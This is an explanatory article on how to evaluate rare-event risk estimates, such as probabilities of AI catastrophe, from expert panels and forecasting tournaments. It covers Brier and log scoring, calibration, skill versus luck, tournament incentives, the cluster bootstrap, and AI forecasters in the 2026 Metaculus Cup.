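# How to evaluate rare-event risk estimates from small expert panels and forecasting tournaments

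## Where rare-event estimates come from and how forecasts are scored

A rare-event risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to an event that has seldom or never happened, such as a war between nuclear powers or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts can estimate familiar dangers by counting past cases. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the yearly risk of dying in a flood in the United States as 1 in 8 million, based on past deaths. There are no recorded AI catastrophes to count, so a probability for one expresses the forecaster's degree of belief, given the evidence they have. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that unique events can have probabilities at all. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it has precedents depends on which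 class of events one puts it in.

Governments and companies want such numbers anyway, and the estimates they get differ widely. In late spring 2026, the median AI expert on one panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 other experts judge 24 categories of AI risk. Those experts' average probability of "catastrophic outcomes" by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the categories. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language version of the study, the researchers add that a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks for governing risk.

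The two estimates differ at least partly because the panels defined catastrophe differently. The first panel meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, while the second counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Which estimate to believe also depends on who the forecasters were, how the researchers questioned them, and whether anyone has checked forecasts of this kind against events.

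### Who produces the numbers

In a forecasting tournament, people or AI systems give probabilities for set questions. The organisers fix a deadline for each question and criteria for its *resolution*, the official decision on whether the event occurred, and then score everyone. The Metaculus Cup, which a forecasting website runs each season, is a current example. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one question in the contest that ended in September 2026 was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data-centre development.

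In a one-off survey, researchers ask a large group a question once and publish the spread of answers. The best-known example is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. The question had no deadline, so there will never be a date when the answers can be scored.

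The 0.3% came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. The institute surveys the same people every month, so questions with near dates can resolve while the panel is still running. For the survey on catastrophes, summarised in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it also asked superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments) and members of the public.

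The 10% figures came from a Delphi panel, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Saeri and colleagues had their experts rate each risk and write down reasons, then showed them the others' answers and let them revise, over three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for members to defer to the most eminent person present, and the feedback resolves disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently. Neither feature adds evidence about future events, and a panel can converge on a wrong number. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies.

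Clients can hire a professional team to forecast a question of their own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Some groups are very small. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill most of humanity by 2200. The alternative is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 7 cents implies a probability of about 7%. Markets mostly cover questions of general interest, and traders who bet correctly on human extinction could not collect their winnings.

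In 2026 AI systems caught up with many human forecasters. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The strongest systems are often ensembles, in which language models from several companies research different parts of a question, gather data and debate the answer. Developers can also restrict a system to information from before a past event and test how different instructions would have changed its forecast, which they can't do with a person. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, objects to the headlines and argues for using people and AI together.

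Some of these systems now forecast catastrophe. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. In a much simpler exercise, Kauk asked 241 language models without web access the 2023 survey's extinction question and got a median of 10%. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Models that have learned from the same polls provide fewer independent opinions than there are models.

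### Tournaments up to 2022

Most of this work goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed radically about where the Cold War was heading. Tetlock collected checkable political and economic forecasts from a wide range of experts and waited to see which came true, as Harford recounts in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, a column printed in Arabic. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* became famous for finding that the experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

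The chimpanzee benchmark is ambiguous. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that "chimpanzee" usually means a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability. A chimpanzee that picked one outcome at random and declared it certain would do much worse. In his example of a football match that can end in a win, a draw or a loss, its penalty would be twice as large on average.

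Tetlock's remedy was to make forecasters commit to a number, an objective measure and a date. Intelligence agencies also had reason to want this. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but they reported "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, President Kennedy seems to have thought the phrase meant better odds than that.

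From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored four large tournaments in which five university teams competed to get the best probability estimates from crowds. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, won by a wide margin each year. Its thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 events. Early questions included who would be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012. Mellers and colleagues credit the victory to finding talented people, training them in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, grouping the best with one another, and combining the forecasts with a formula that beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%.

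"Superforecaster" began as this project's name for the top 2% of its forecasters at the end of each year. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes identifying them by starting with thousands of people, posing 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. This method can't be used with questions about the year 2100 because they won't resolve for decades.

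In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used a tournament to forecast such questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and covered nuclear weapons, engineered and natural disease, and AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, according to The Irish Times, and the other 80 were experts. Most of the experts were *domain experts*, chosen for their knowledge of a subject rather than their forecasting record. The organisers' announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

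### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Write p for the probability that the forecaster gave, and x for the outcome: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared distance between them:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

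Log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Here too 0 is perfect, but every other value is negative, so higher is better. A forecast of 20% comes out like this:

| Scoring rule | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, as above | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, two-term version | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Log score | −0.22 | −1.61 |

The two-term version, which IARPA used, adds the squared error on "it happens" to the squared error on "it does not", which doubles the score for yes-or-no questions. MacKay halves the sum and makes it negative, so that higher scores are better. Even specialists make mistakes with these conventions. Mellers and colleagues define the two-term sum and write it out for a 60% forecast, but they print the results as 0.16 and 0.36 when the sums come to 0.32 and 0.72. Before comparing Brier scores from two publications, it helps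 to work out what a constant 50% forecast would have scored in each.

The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the Brier score for that question is 1, which has little effect on an average over a few hundred questions. The log score is minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity no matter how many other questions there are. MacKay compares this forecaster to a gambler who has bet everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

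Both rules are *proper*: forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is q and reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast p, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a score of 0.16 if they report 20%, 0.17 if they report 10%, and 0.20 if they report 0%. For the log score, the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero again gives p = q.

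A scoring rule can look fair but lack this property. Suppose the organisers penalised forecasters by the absolute difference between p and x. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20%, but only 0.20 for reporting 0%. Anyone trying to win would therefore report 0% for every unlikely event.

Even a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only while the reward is proportional to the score. MacKay shows how a winner-takes-all prize removes that incentive. With a few football matches left, a forecaster in second or third place has a better chance of winning by exaggerating. MacKay, who was leading his mathematics department's first tournament near the end, gave more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. Selecting the top 2% creates some of the same temptation because it is also a cut-off, though exaggeration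 hurts a forecaster's chances more as the number of questions grows.

### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines *calibration* and *discrimination*. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

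Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, 20 of which happen. Forecaster A says 20% every time. Forecaster B says 60% for 20 of the events, 12 of which happen, and 10% for the other 80, 8 of which happen. Forecaster C divides the events into the same two groups but says 90% for the first and 0% for the second.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
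| A | 20% throughout | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| B | 60% or 10% | 0.120 | −0.39 |
| C | 90% or 0% | 0.146 | minus infinity |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. B is equally well calibrated and also discriminates between events that happen and events that don't. C discriminates exactly as well as B and is badly overconfident, yet it still beats A on the Brier score. C gets the worst possible log score because it gave zero probability to eight events that happened.

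The arithmetic behind the Brier column is a standard decomposition. When a forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities,

mean Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. In the example it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for everyone. Discrimination is the average squared difference between f and the observed frequency in each group of questions that received the same probability. It is 0.04 for B and C. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. It is zero for A and B and 0.026 for C. MacKay uses the older names "resolution" for discrimination and "reliability" for calibration error, but both words also have other meanings in forecasting.

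Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single estimate, such as 0.3% by 2030, cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated. We can only check whether, on other questions, events happened about as often as the same forecasters said they would.

### What a score leaves open

A forecaster may not be able to repeat a good score. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters stayed accurate from year to year. If luck alone had produced their scores, the winners of one season would have fallen back towards the average in the next.

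Accuracy under one set of conditions also may not hold under others. MacKay won that first tournament, in 2010, with rough estimates, but did much worse once colleagues began to use data from the football federations. In the Good Judgment Project, the strongest behavioural sign of accurate forecasters was how often they revised their forecasts. Panel members who answer a question only once can't show that skill.

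Catastrophes are unlike any of the events in the scored set. Harford drily calls setting a deadline and waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Skill also does not automatically carry over to new kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?), they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, two critics argue that these probabilities, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people meet, do not come from a validated model or method. That fairly describes the scoring record, though an estimate made without a validated method may still be roughly right.

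By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's near-term questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were equally accurate overall. The two groups' estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 had differed sixfold, and their equal accuracy on the near-term questions gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

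## How much of a tournament score is skill and how much is luck

The 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament are a short record. Any record reflects both skill and luck, and the share of each matters when someone cites a forecaster's past accuracy as a reason to believe a new estimate.

### Skill, question noise and shared shocks

When everyone in a tournament answers the same questions, their average scores differ because of lasting skill, question noise and shared shocks. Lasting skill is the part of the difference that would recur on a new set of questions. Question noise is the luck of individual outcomes. If an event really has a 70% chance and it happens, a forecaster who said 70% will score worse than one who said 90%. Shared shocks are surprises that affect several questions at once. An unexpected ceasefire might settle five questions about the same war, and forecasters who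 were optimistic about peace would gain on all five.

Question noise shrinks as questions accumulate, because good and bad luck tend to cancel. Write S for the variance of skill across forecasters, E for the variance of the noise on a single question, and n for the number of questions. If the questions are independent, averaging cuts the noise variance to E/n. The *reliability* of the score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between forecasters, is

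r = S / (S + E/n)

Reliability (r) is 0 when luck explains all the differences in scores and 1 when skill does. Nobody can observe S directly, but if the same people answer two separate sets of n questions, the correlation between their two scores estimates r.

Suppose r is 0.4 in a tournament of 30 questions. Then E/30 is 1.5 times S, so E is 45 times S. The table shows what r would be for the same forecasters over other numbers of questions, and how well someone who finished two standard deviations above average should expect to do in a second tournament of the same length.

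| Questions | Reliability | Expected next result of a forecaster who scored 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.4 above |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.8 above |
| 50 | 0.53 | 1.1 above |
| 100 | 0.69 | 1.4 above |
| 400 | 0.90 | 1.8 above |

The last column is the reliability multiplied by two. The drop is *regression to the mean*. People at the top of a leaderboard are usually both good and lucky, and only the skill carries over. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, then after 30 questions there is about a 95% chance that our forecaster is more skilled than average, and about a 20% chance that they score below average next time.

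Shared shocks make scores less reliable than they appear in the table. If questions come in groups of m, and the noise within a group has correlation ρ, n questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Fifty questions in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 17 independent questions. In the hypothetical tournament, that would cut the reliability from 0.53 to 0.27.

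Some luck affects scores for a whole season. In a year when most feared events fail to happen, the scores of forecasters who lean towards "no" overstate their skill. If this kind of luck has variance C, the formula becomes S / (S + C + E/n), and adding questions from the same season does not reduce C. Telling whether a forecaster was skilled or just suited to that year requires results from another season.

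### How many questions it takes to separate two forecasters

A coin-toss example from MacKay shows why question noise is so large. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster is always ten points off, saying 60% or 40%, and scores 0.16 when the error is towards the outcome and 0.36 when it is away from it. The error raises the second forecaster's average score by only 0.01, to 0.26, while luck moves the score on each question by 0.10 either way.

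Over n questions, the effect of luck on the average score falls to 0.10/√n. It takes 100 questions to bring it down to 0.01, the size of the difference in skill. Even then, the worse forecaster wins about 16% of the time, falling to about 2% after 400 questions. Smaller errors are much harder to detect because the Brier penalty is the square of the error. For a forecaster who is five points off, the penalty is a quarter as large but the effect of luck is only halved, so it takes four times as many questions to reach the same confidence.

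Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a fuller simulation, which again includes a perfect forecaster. Each of its 1,000 runs drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated an outcome for each. To make each noisy forecast, the simulation converted the true probability to log odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), added a random error and converted the result back. In log odds, a move from 94.5% to 99.5% is much bigger than one from 50% to 55%, as it should be. The errors had standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. An error of 0.5 turns a 50% forecast into 62% or 38%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the forecasts were on average 6.5 percentage points away from the true probabilities.

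The simulation then compared log scores on the same questions with a paired t-test, which checks whether an average difference is larger than chance would explain. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference was significant less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, the forecaster with an error of 0.5 beat the perfect one about 24% of the time, and even the noisiest forecaster won about 8% of the time. These conditions were favourable for detecting skill, because the questions were independent and one contestant knew every true probability.

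In the discussion below the article, a reader asked whether a difference that 100 questions can't reveal matters. The author replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter. The reader's point is reasonable for someone choosing between two forecasters on everyday questions, since either will do if they are that hard to tell apart. It is weaker when the forecasts concern a catastrophe, because a small difference in probability can change how much a government should spend.

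Real tournaments have no perfect forecaster to compare with, but MacKay gives a rule that doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores over n questions is at most δ/√n. For forecasts that differ by about 0.1, a gap is unlikely to be luck if it exceeds 0.02 over 100 questions, or about 0.03 over 38. Superforecasters and domain experts could therefore have differed modestly in skill in 2022 and still scored about the same.

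MacKay applied the rule to the 64-match football tournament he won in 2010. He finished 0.002 ahead of the runner-up, his head of department, who had submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that he probably got lucky, and that the rankings of the top 15 or 20 players were accurate only to within about three to five positions.

### Why the best forecaster often loses a large contest

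Identifying the best forecaster in a large field is harder than comparing two people. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 300 entrants and found that the winner often ranked well down the field in true accuracy.

Each simulated contest had 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points. An entrant with an error of σ reported the true probability plus or minus σ, with the direction chosen at random for each question. In one-on-one contests, a forecaster whose error was five percentage points smaller than the opponent's won between 73% and 78% of the time, and one whose error was ten points smaller won between 87% and 92%.

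Aldous then spread the 300 entrants' errors evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

The best entrants all give nearly the same probabilities, close to the true ones, so they all get nearly the same score. Entrants whose probabilities are off by around ten percentage points do worse on average, but there are many of them and their errors go in different directions, so their scores vary more. In the coin-toss example, each has roughly a 15% chance of beating a perfect forecaster. Out of 100 such entrants, about 15 will do so, and the luckiest will win by a comfortable margin.

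The paradox is strongest when some entrants are almost perfect. When Aldous gave even the best entrant an error of 5, 10 or 15 points, the more accurate forecasters soon became more likely to win than the less accurate ones, though they still won less often than one might guess. The results were much the same for the ten highest finishers, which matters for any scheme that selects a top group.

It is hard to say how far this applies to real tournaments, because nobody knows how close the best forecasters come to the true probabilities. Aldous also points out that his simulated entrants made their mistakes independently. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. The simulations show that a forecaster with a 75% chance of beating any one slightly weaker rival can still have a very small chance of beating all of them, but they don't show that real winners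 are usually mediocre.

### How prizes for first place reward extreme forecasts

So far we have assumed that entrants report the probabilities they believe. A winner-takes-all prize gives those who are behind a reason to exaggerate, and a small example shows how much they can gain by doing so.

Suppose only first place wins a prize, and you trail the leader by 0.3 in total Brier score with ten questions left, each of them a coin toss. If you both answer 50% every time, you each add 0.25 per question and you can't win. If you instead answer 70% or 30% at random while the leader stays at 50%, you will overtake the leader if you favor the correct outcome on at least seven questions, which happens 17% of the time. On average the gamble makes your final score worse by 0.4, but finishing tenth instead of second makes no difference to your prize.

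The same logic applies from the start in a large field, where an honest forecaster of ordinary ability has almost no chance of coming first. Aldous mentions a forecasting challenge that IARPA announced in 2018, with $200,000 in prizes for top performers, and asks whether such prizes help identify the best forecasters. At MacKay's university, the organisers switched to log scores after 2014. Some players still made forecasts with complete certainty near the end, were wrong, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

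Forecasters who exaggerate to win a tournament can most easily do so by rounding small probabilities down to zero, which affects risk estimates. Under the Brier score, someone who does this scores slightly better each time an unlikely event doesn't happen. People who treat 2% and 0.02% as the same number can therefore rank higher in a tournament.

Organisers can reduce the temptation by paying in proportion to points, as the Metaculus Cup does for its human entrants, or by collecting every forecast before any question resolves. With either method, forecasters still benefit from being able to say they won.

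### Evidence that skill lasts

Forecasters' rankings in one season help predict their rankings in the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that rankings in the Good Judgment Project correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. These correlations are close to the hypothetical 0.4 above, though a season had over 100 questions rather than 30.

The project also ran prediction markets and ranked traders by their earnings, but the correlations there were only 0.25 and 0.18. A trader's profit depends on the size and timing of bets as well as on judgment, so even very large winnings are weak evidence of forecasting skill. According to Hindustan Times, a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in that market's history. Some trader would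 hold that rank even if returns depended entirely on luck.

Another analysis of Good Judgment Project data, covering 515 forecasters over four seasons, found a much higher correlation. When the questions each forecaster had answered were split at random into two halves of about 21, accuracy on one half had a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on the other. If the simple formula held, a reliability of 0.75 over 21 questions would mean more than 0.9 over a season of 100, far above the correlations between seasons.

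Part of the gap probably comes from comparing ranks with scores and from using different samples. But a random split also puts questions from the same months into both halves, so a forecaster who worked hard that year, or whose general outlook happened to suit that year's events, scores well in both. The correlation between seasons is the better guide to whether a past winner's next forecast deserves trust, because it leaves out advantages that lasted only one season.

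According to a 2015 paper that Aldous quotes, superforecasters maintained their accuracy for two years in a row, which is better than we would expect from these numbers. Hindustan Times reports that they could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The top 2% of a bell curve averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a reliability of 0.4, the group's average should fall to about 1.0 the following year, which would still put its typical member ahead of five people in six. The project also placed its superforecasters in elite teams, so their later accuracy reflects the benefit of strong teammates as well as the skill that got them selected. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

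### Psychological tests and proficiency tests

A new expert panel usually has no scores, so researchers have looked for signs of skill that don't require waiting for them. They could compare these signs with past accuracy in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a follow-up that IARPA ran in 2018 and 2019. Atanasov and Himmelstein belonged to one of the competing teams.

In the first season, 326 volunteers made at least five forecasts each. Their accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve had a correlation of 0.36 with their accuracy on the other 94. The second season used 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the correlation was 0.54. The volunteers chose which questions to answer and averaged 14 out of 188, while the paid workers averaged about 55 out of 398. The volunteers' fewer answers probably explain some of the difference in correlation,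 because a score based on a handful of questions is mostly noise.

The team also gave the volunteers tests of numerical reasoning, pattern completion, open-mindedness and political knowledge, which together took 51 minutes on average. No single test predicted accuracy well. Scores for completing number series had a correlation with accuracy of 0.15 in the first season and 0.30 in the second. Open-mindedness had a correlation of 0.15 in the first season and no correlation in the second. Together with age, sex and education, the tests accounted for 14% of the lasting differences between forecasters in the first season, and a shorter set of tests accounted for 11% in the second.

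By the time 20 questions had resolved, forecasters' past accuracy was already more informative than their test results. In the volunteer season, after 80 questions had resolved, past accuracy, test results and demographic facts together accounted for 57% of the differences in accuracy on the remaining questions under a statistical model that adjusted for question difficulty, and 34% under a simpler average. Among the paid workers, the model that adjusted for difficulty reached 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

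Until about 40 questions had resolved, the best predictor of a volunteer's skill was how many forecasts they had made. This fits the Good Judgment Project's finding that forecasters who revised their forecasts often were more accurate.

Professional standing is a poor guide to forecasting skill. Among the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, one found no correlation between forecasting accuracy and the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and citations. Another found that more cited researchers were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.15. In Tetlock's study of political experts, those most in demand as advisers and commentators were more overconfident.

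The Forecasting Proficiency Test predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance in other settings, according to the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project. A group led by Mark Himmelstein developed the test at the Forecasting Research Institute. It combines short-term forecasting questions with cognitive tasks, and the cognitive tasks alone predict about 40% of the variation. One new task checks whether people wrongly treat 9 in 100 as larger than 1 in 10, and another checks how well they revise a probability when they receive new evidence.

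Those figures are impressive for a test that doesn't need a nine-month tournament, though its forecasting questions still take a month or more to resolve. The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. An organiser could reasonably use it to screen a panel or to give some members' answers less weight, but a high score doesn't prove that someone belongs with the superforecasters.

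### The first AI win in a Metaculus Cup

These points apply to the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which made headlines because AI systems took first, second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was under 150 hours. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The contest was small for the conclusions people drew from it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts a Cup at about fifty questions and says that the results contain a heavy dose of luck. Hindustan Times counts "hundreds" of entrants, but most people who enter a Cup are not serious contenders. Metaculus (2026) gives figures for three earlier ones:

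| Cup | Entrants | Entrants who forecast more than 75% of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 |

In each of those Cups, everyone who finished above Metaculus's own bot came from the right-hand column. Points accumulate across questions and over time, so entrants who forecast little can't get near the top. The 2026 winner probably had to beat about fifty active rivals, which is still enough for luck to matter a lot.

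Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives the standings on 20 August, about two weeks before the tournament ended. The leading bot had 660.6 points and a human was second with 620.6, a gap of 6%. Another AI system had taken second place by the end, so the order near the top was still changing. The newsletter's author works with Preseen and has some reason to promote the bots, but describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head competitions.

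If the reliability of scores over fifty questions is 0.53, as in the hypothetical, the winner of a field of fifty should expect to finish around sixth in the next Cup. Preseen's results fit that pattern, as it came third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in the summer. One company's fall is weak evidence, though, since the opposition may also have improved. Liang's bot was leading a separate, AI-only competition when the Cup ended, which is better evidence of its quality than the win alone.

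The bots' three places in the top five are stronger evidence about AI forecasters in general than the win is about any one of them. How much stronger depends on how many of the serious entrants were bots. If 5 of 50 were bots, and they were no better or worse than the humans, the chance that they would take at least three of the top five places would be about 0.5%. If 15 of 50 were bots, it would be about 15%. Both figures assume that the bots succeed or fail independently, but many of them run on the same few language models, so a lucky outcome for one is likely to be a lucky outcome for several.

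Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which selected professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). On the individual leaderboard, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

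A non-significant result does not show that two teams are equal. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points per question in either direction, so either team could have been several points better. That margin still rules out a gap as large as the professionals' lead of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead in spring 2026 was 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, which was also not significant according to Metaculus (2026). The ten best bots that spring had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, but the confidence interval around each score was about 8.5 points wide, so nobody could say with confidence which bot was best.

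Astral Codex Ten cites the Cup as an example of AI forecasters equalling or beating top human performance. Together, the Cup and the professional comparison reasonably support "equalling" for questions that resolve within a few months. The Cup win alone is weaker evidence, because bots somewhat worse than the best humans could have won it. Metaculus (2026) lists another Cup from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, which offers a further test.

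Repeated high finishes are better evidence of skill than a single win. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford won a 2025 contest with 2,975 participants and that he regularly finishes in the top 20 or so. If finishing positions were random, we would expect fewer than one person in a field that size to reach the top 20 in two given years.

### How to check a small leaderboard

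Someone with the question-by-question scores can do much better than read the ranking. The calculations fit in a spreadsheet.

To compare two forecasters, an evaluator can subtract one's score from the other's on each question both answered, then average the differences. A question that surprised everyone hurts both scores, and the subtraction removes the shared part. Metaculus compares professionals and bots using head-to-head scores of this kind, where zero means equal accuracy. The evaluator should, if possible, choose the pair before looking at the results, because the gap between the top and bottom of a list will look large even when everyone is equally good.

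The evaluator then sorts the questions into clusters that could resolve together, such as all those about one election or one company. The *cluster bootstrap* estimates how much the average difference depends on which clusters happened to be in the contest. With ten clusters, the evaluator draws ten at random with replacement, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Drawing single questions instead of whole clusters would treat five questions about one ceasefire as five independent pieces of evidence.

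Say that forecasters A and B shared 40 questions in ten equal clusters, and that A's advantage in average Brier score in each cluster was as follows:

0.10, 0.06, −0.02, 0.04, 0.00, 0.08, −0.05, 0.03, −0.04, 0.02

A's average advantage is 0.022, which would look decisive on most leaderboards. But the bootstrap interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.05, and B is ahead in about 7% of the draws, so A is probably better but B could be. With fewer than about ten clusters, the interval tends to be too narrow, and it is safer to say that the data can't show which is better.

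Finally, pull each score towards the average of the field:

adjusted score = field average + r × (score − field average)

You can estimate r by splitting the clusters into two equal groups and correlating forecasters' scores between them. This correlation, h, is too low for the full set because each group has only half the questions. The reliability formula gives the correction r = 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.25 becomes a reliability of 0.4. If the field averages 0.190 and the leader scored 0.150, the leader's adjusted score is then 0.190 − 0.4 × 0.040 = 0.174. With few forecasters the estimate of r will be rough, so trying several values is worthwhile.

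The averages of forecasters who answered fewer questions need to be shrunk more. In the hypothetical tournament at the start, r would be 0.40 for someone who answered 30 questions and 0.18 for someone who answered 10. Metaculus (2026) instead ranks entrants in its bot tournaments by total points, which stops an entrant with a few lucky answers from leading. But totals also reward answering more questions, so shrunken averages are a better guide to who is most accurate.

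## How changing questions, dates and information distort comparisons

Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's, question by question, is a fair comparison only if both answered the same questions at about the same time. Many published comparisons don't meet that condition. One group may have answered in 2024 and the other in 2026, on different questions and with different information. Part of the gap between their scores then comes from these differences rather than from skill.

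A public argument in 2026 about ForecastBench centered on this problem. ForecastBench is an ongoing contest in which the Forecasting Research Institute scores AI systems and compares them with superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe its design in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks, the contest poses 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from data series such as share prices, inflation expectations and counts of riots. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

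### Four circumstances that change a score

Brier scores, where lower is better, depend partly on how easy the questions are. Someone who knows and reports the true probability expects a score of 0.25 on a coin toss, but only 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores are not comparable across questions with different base rates. Someone who says 5% for a hundred unlikely events can get an average score about one-fifth that of someone who correctly judges a hundred close elections to be 50-50.

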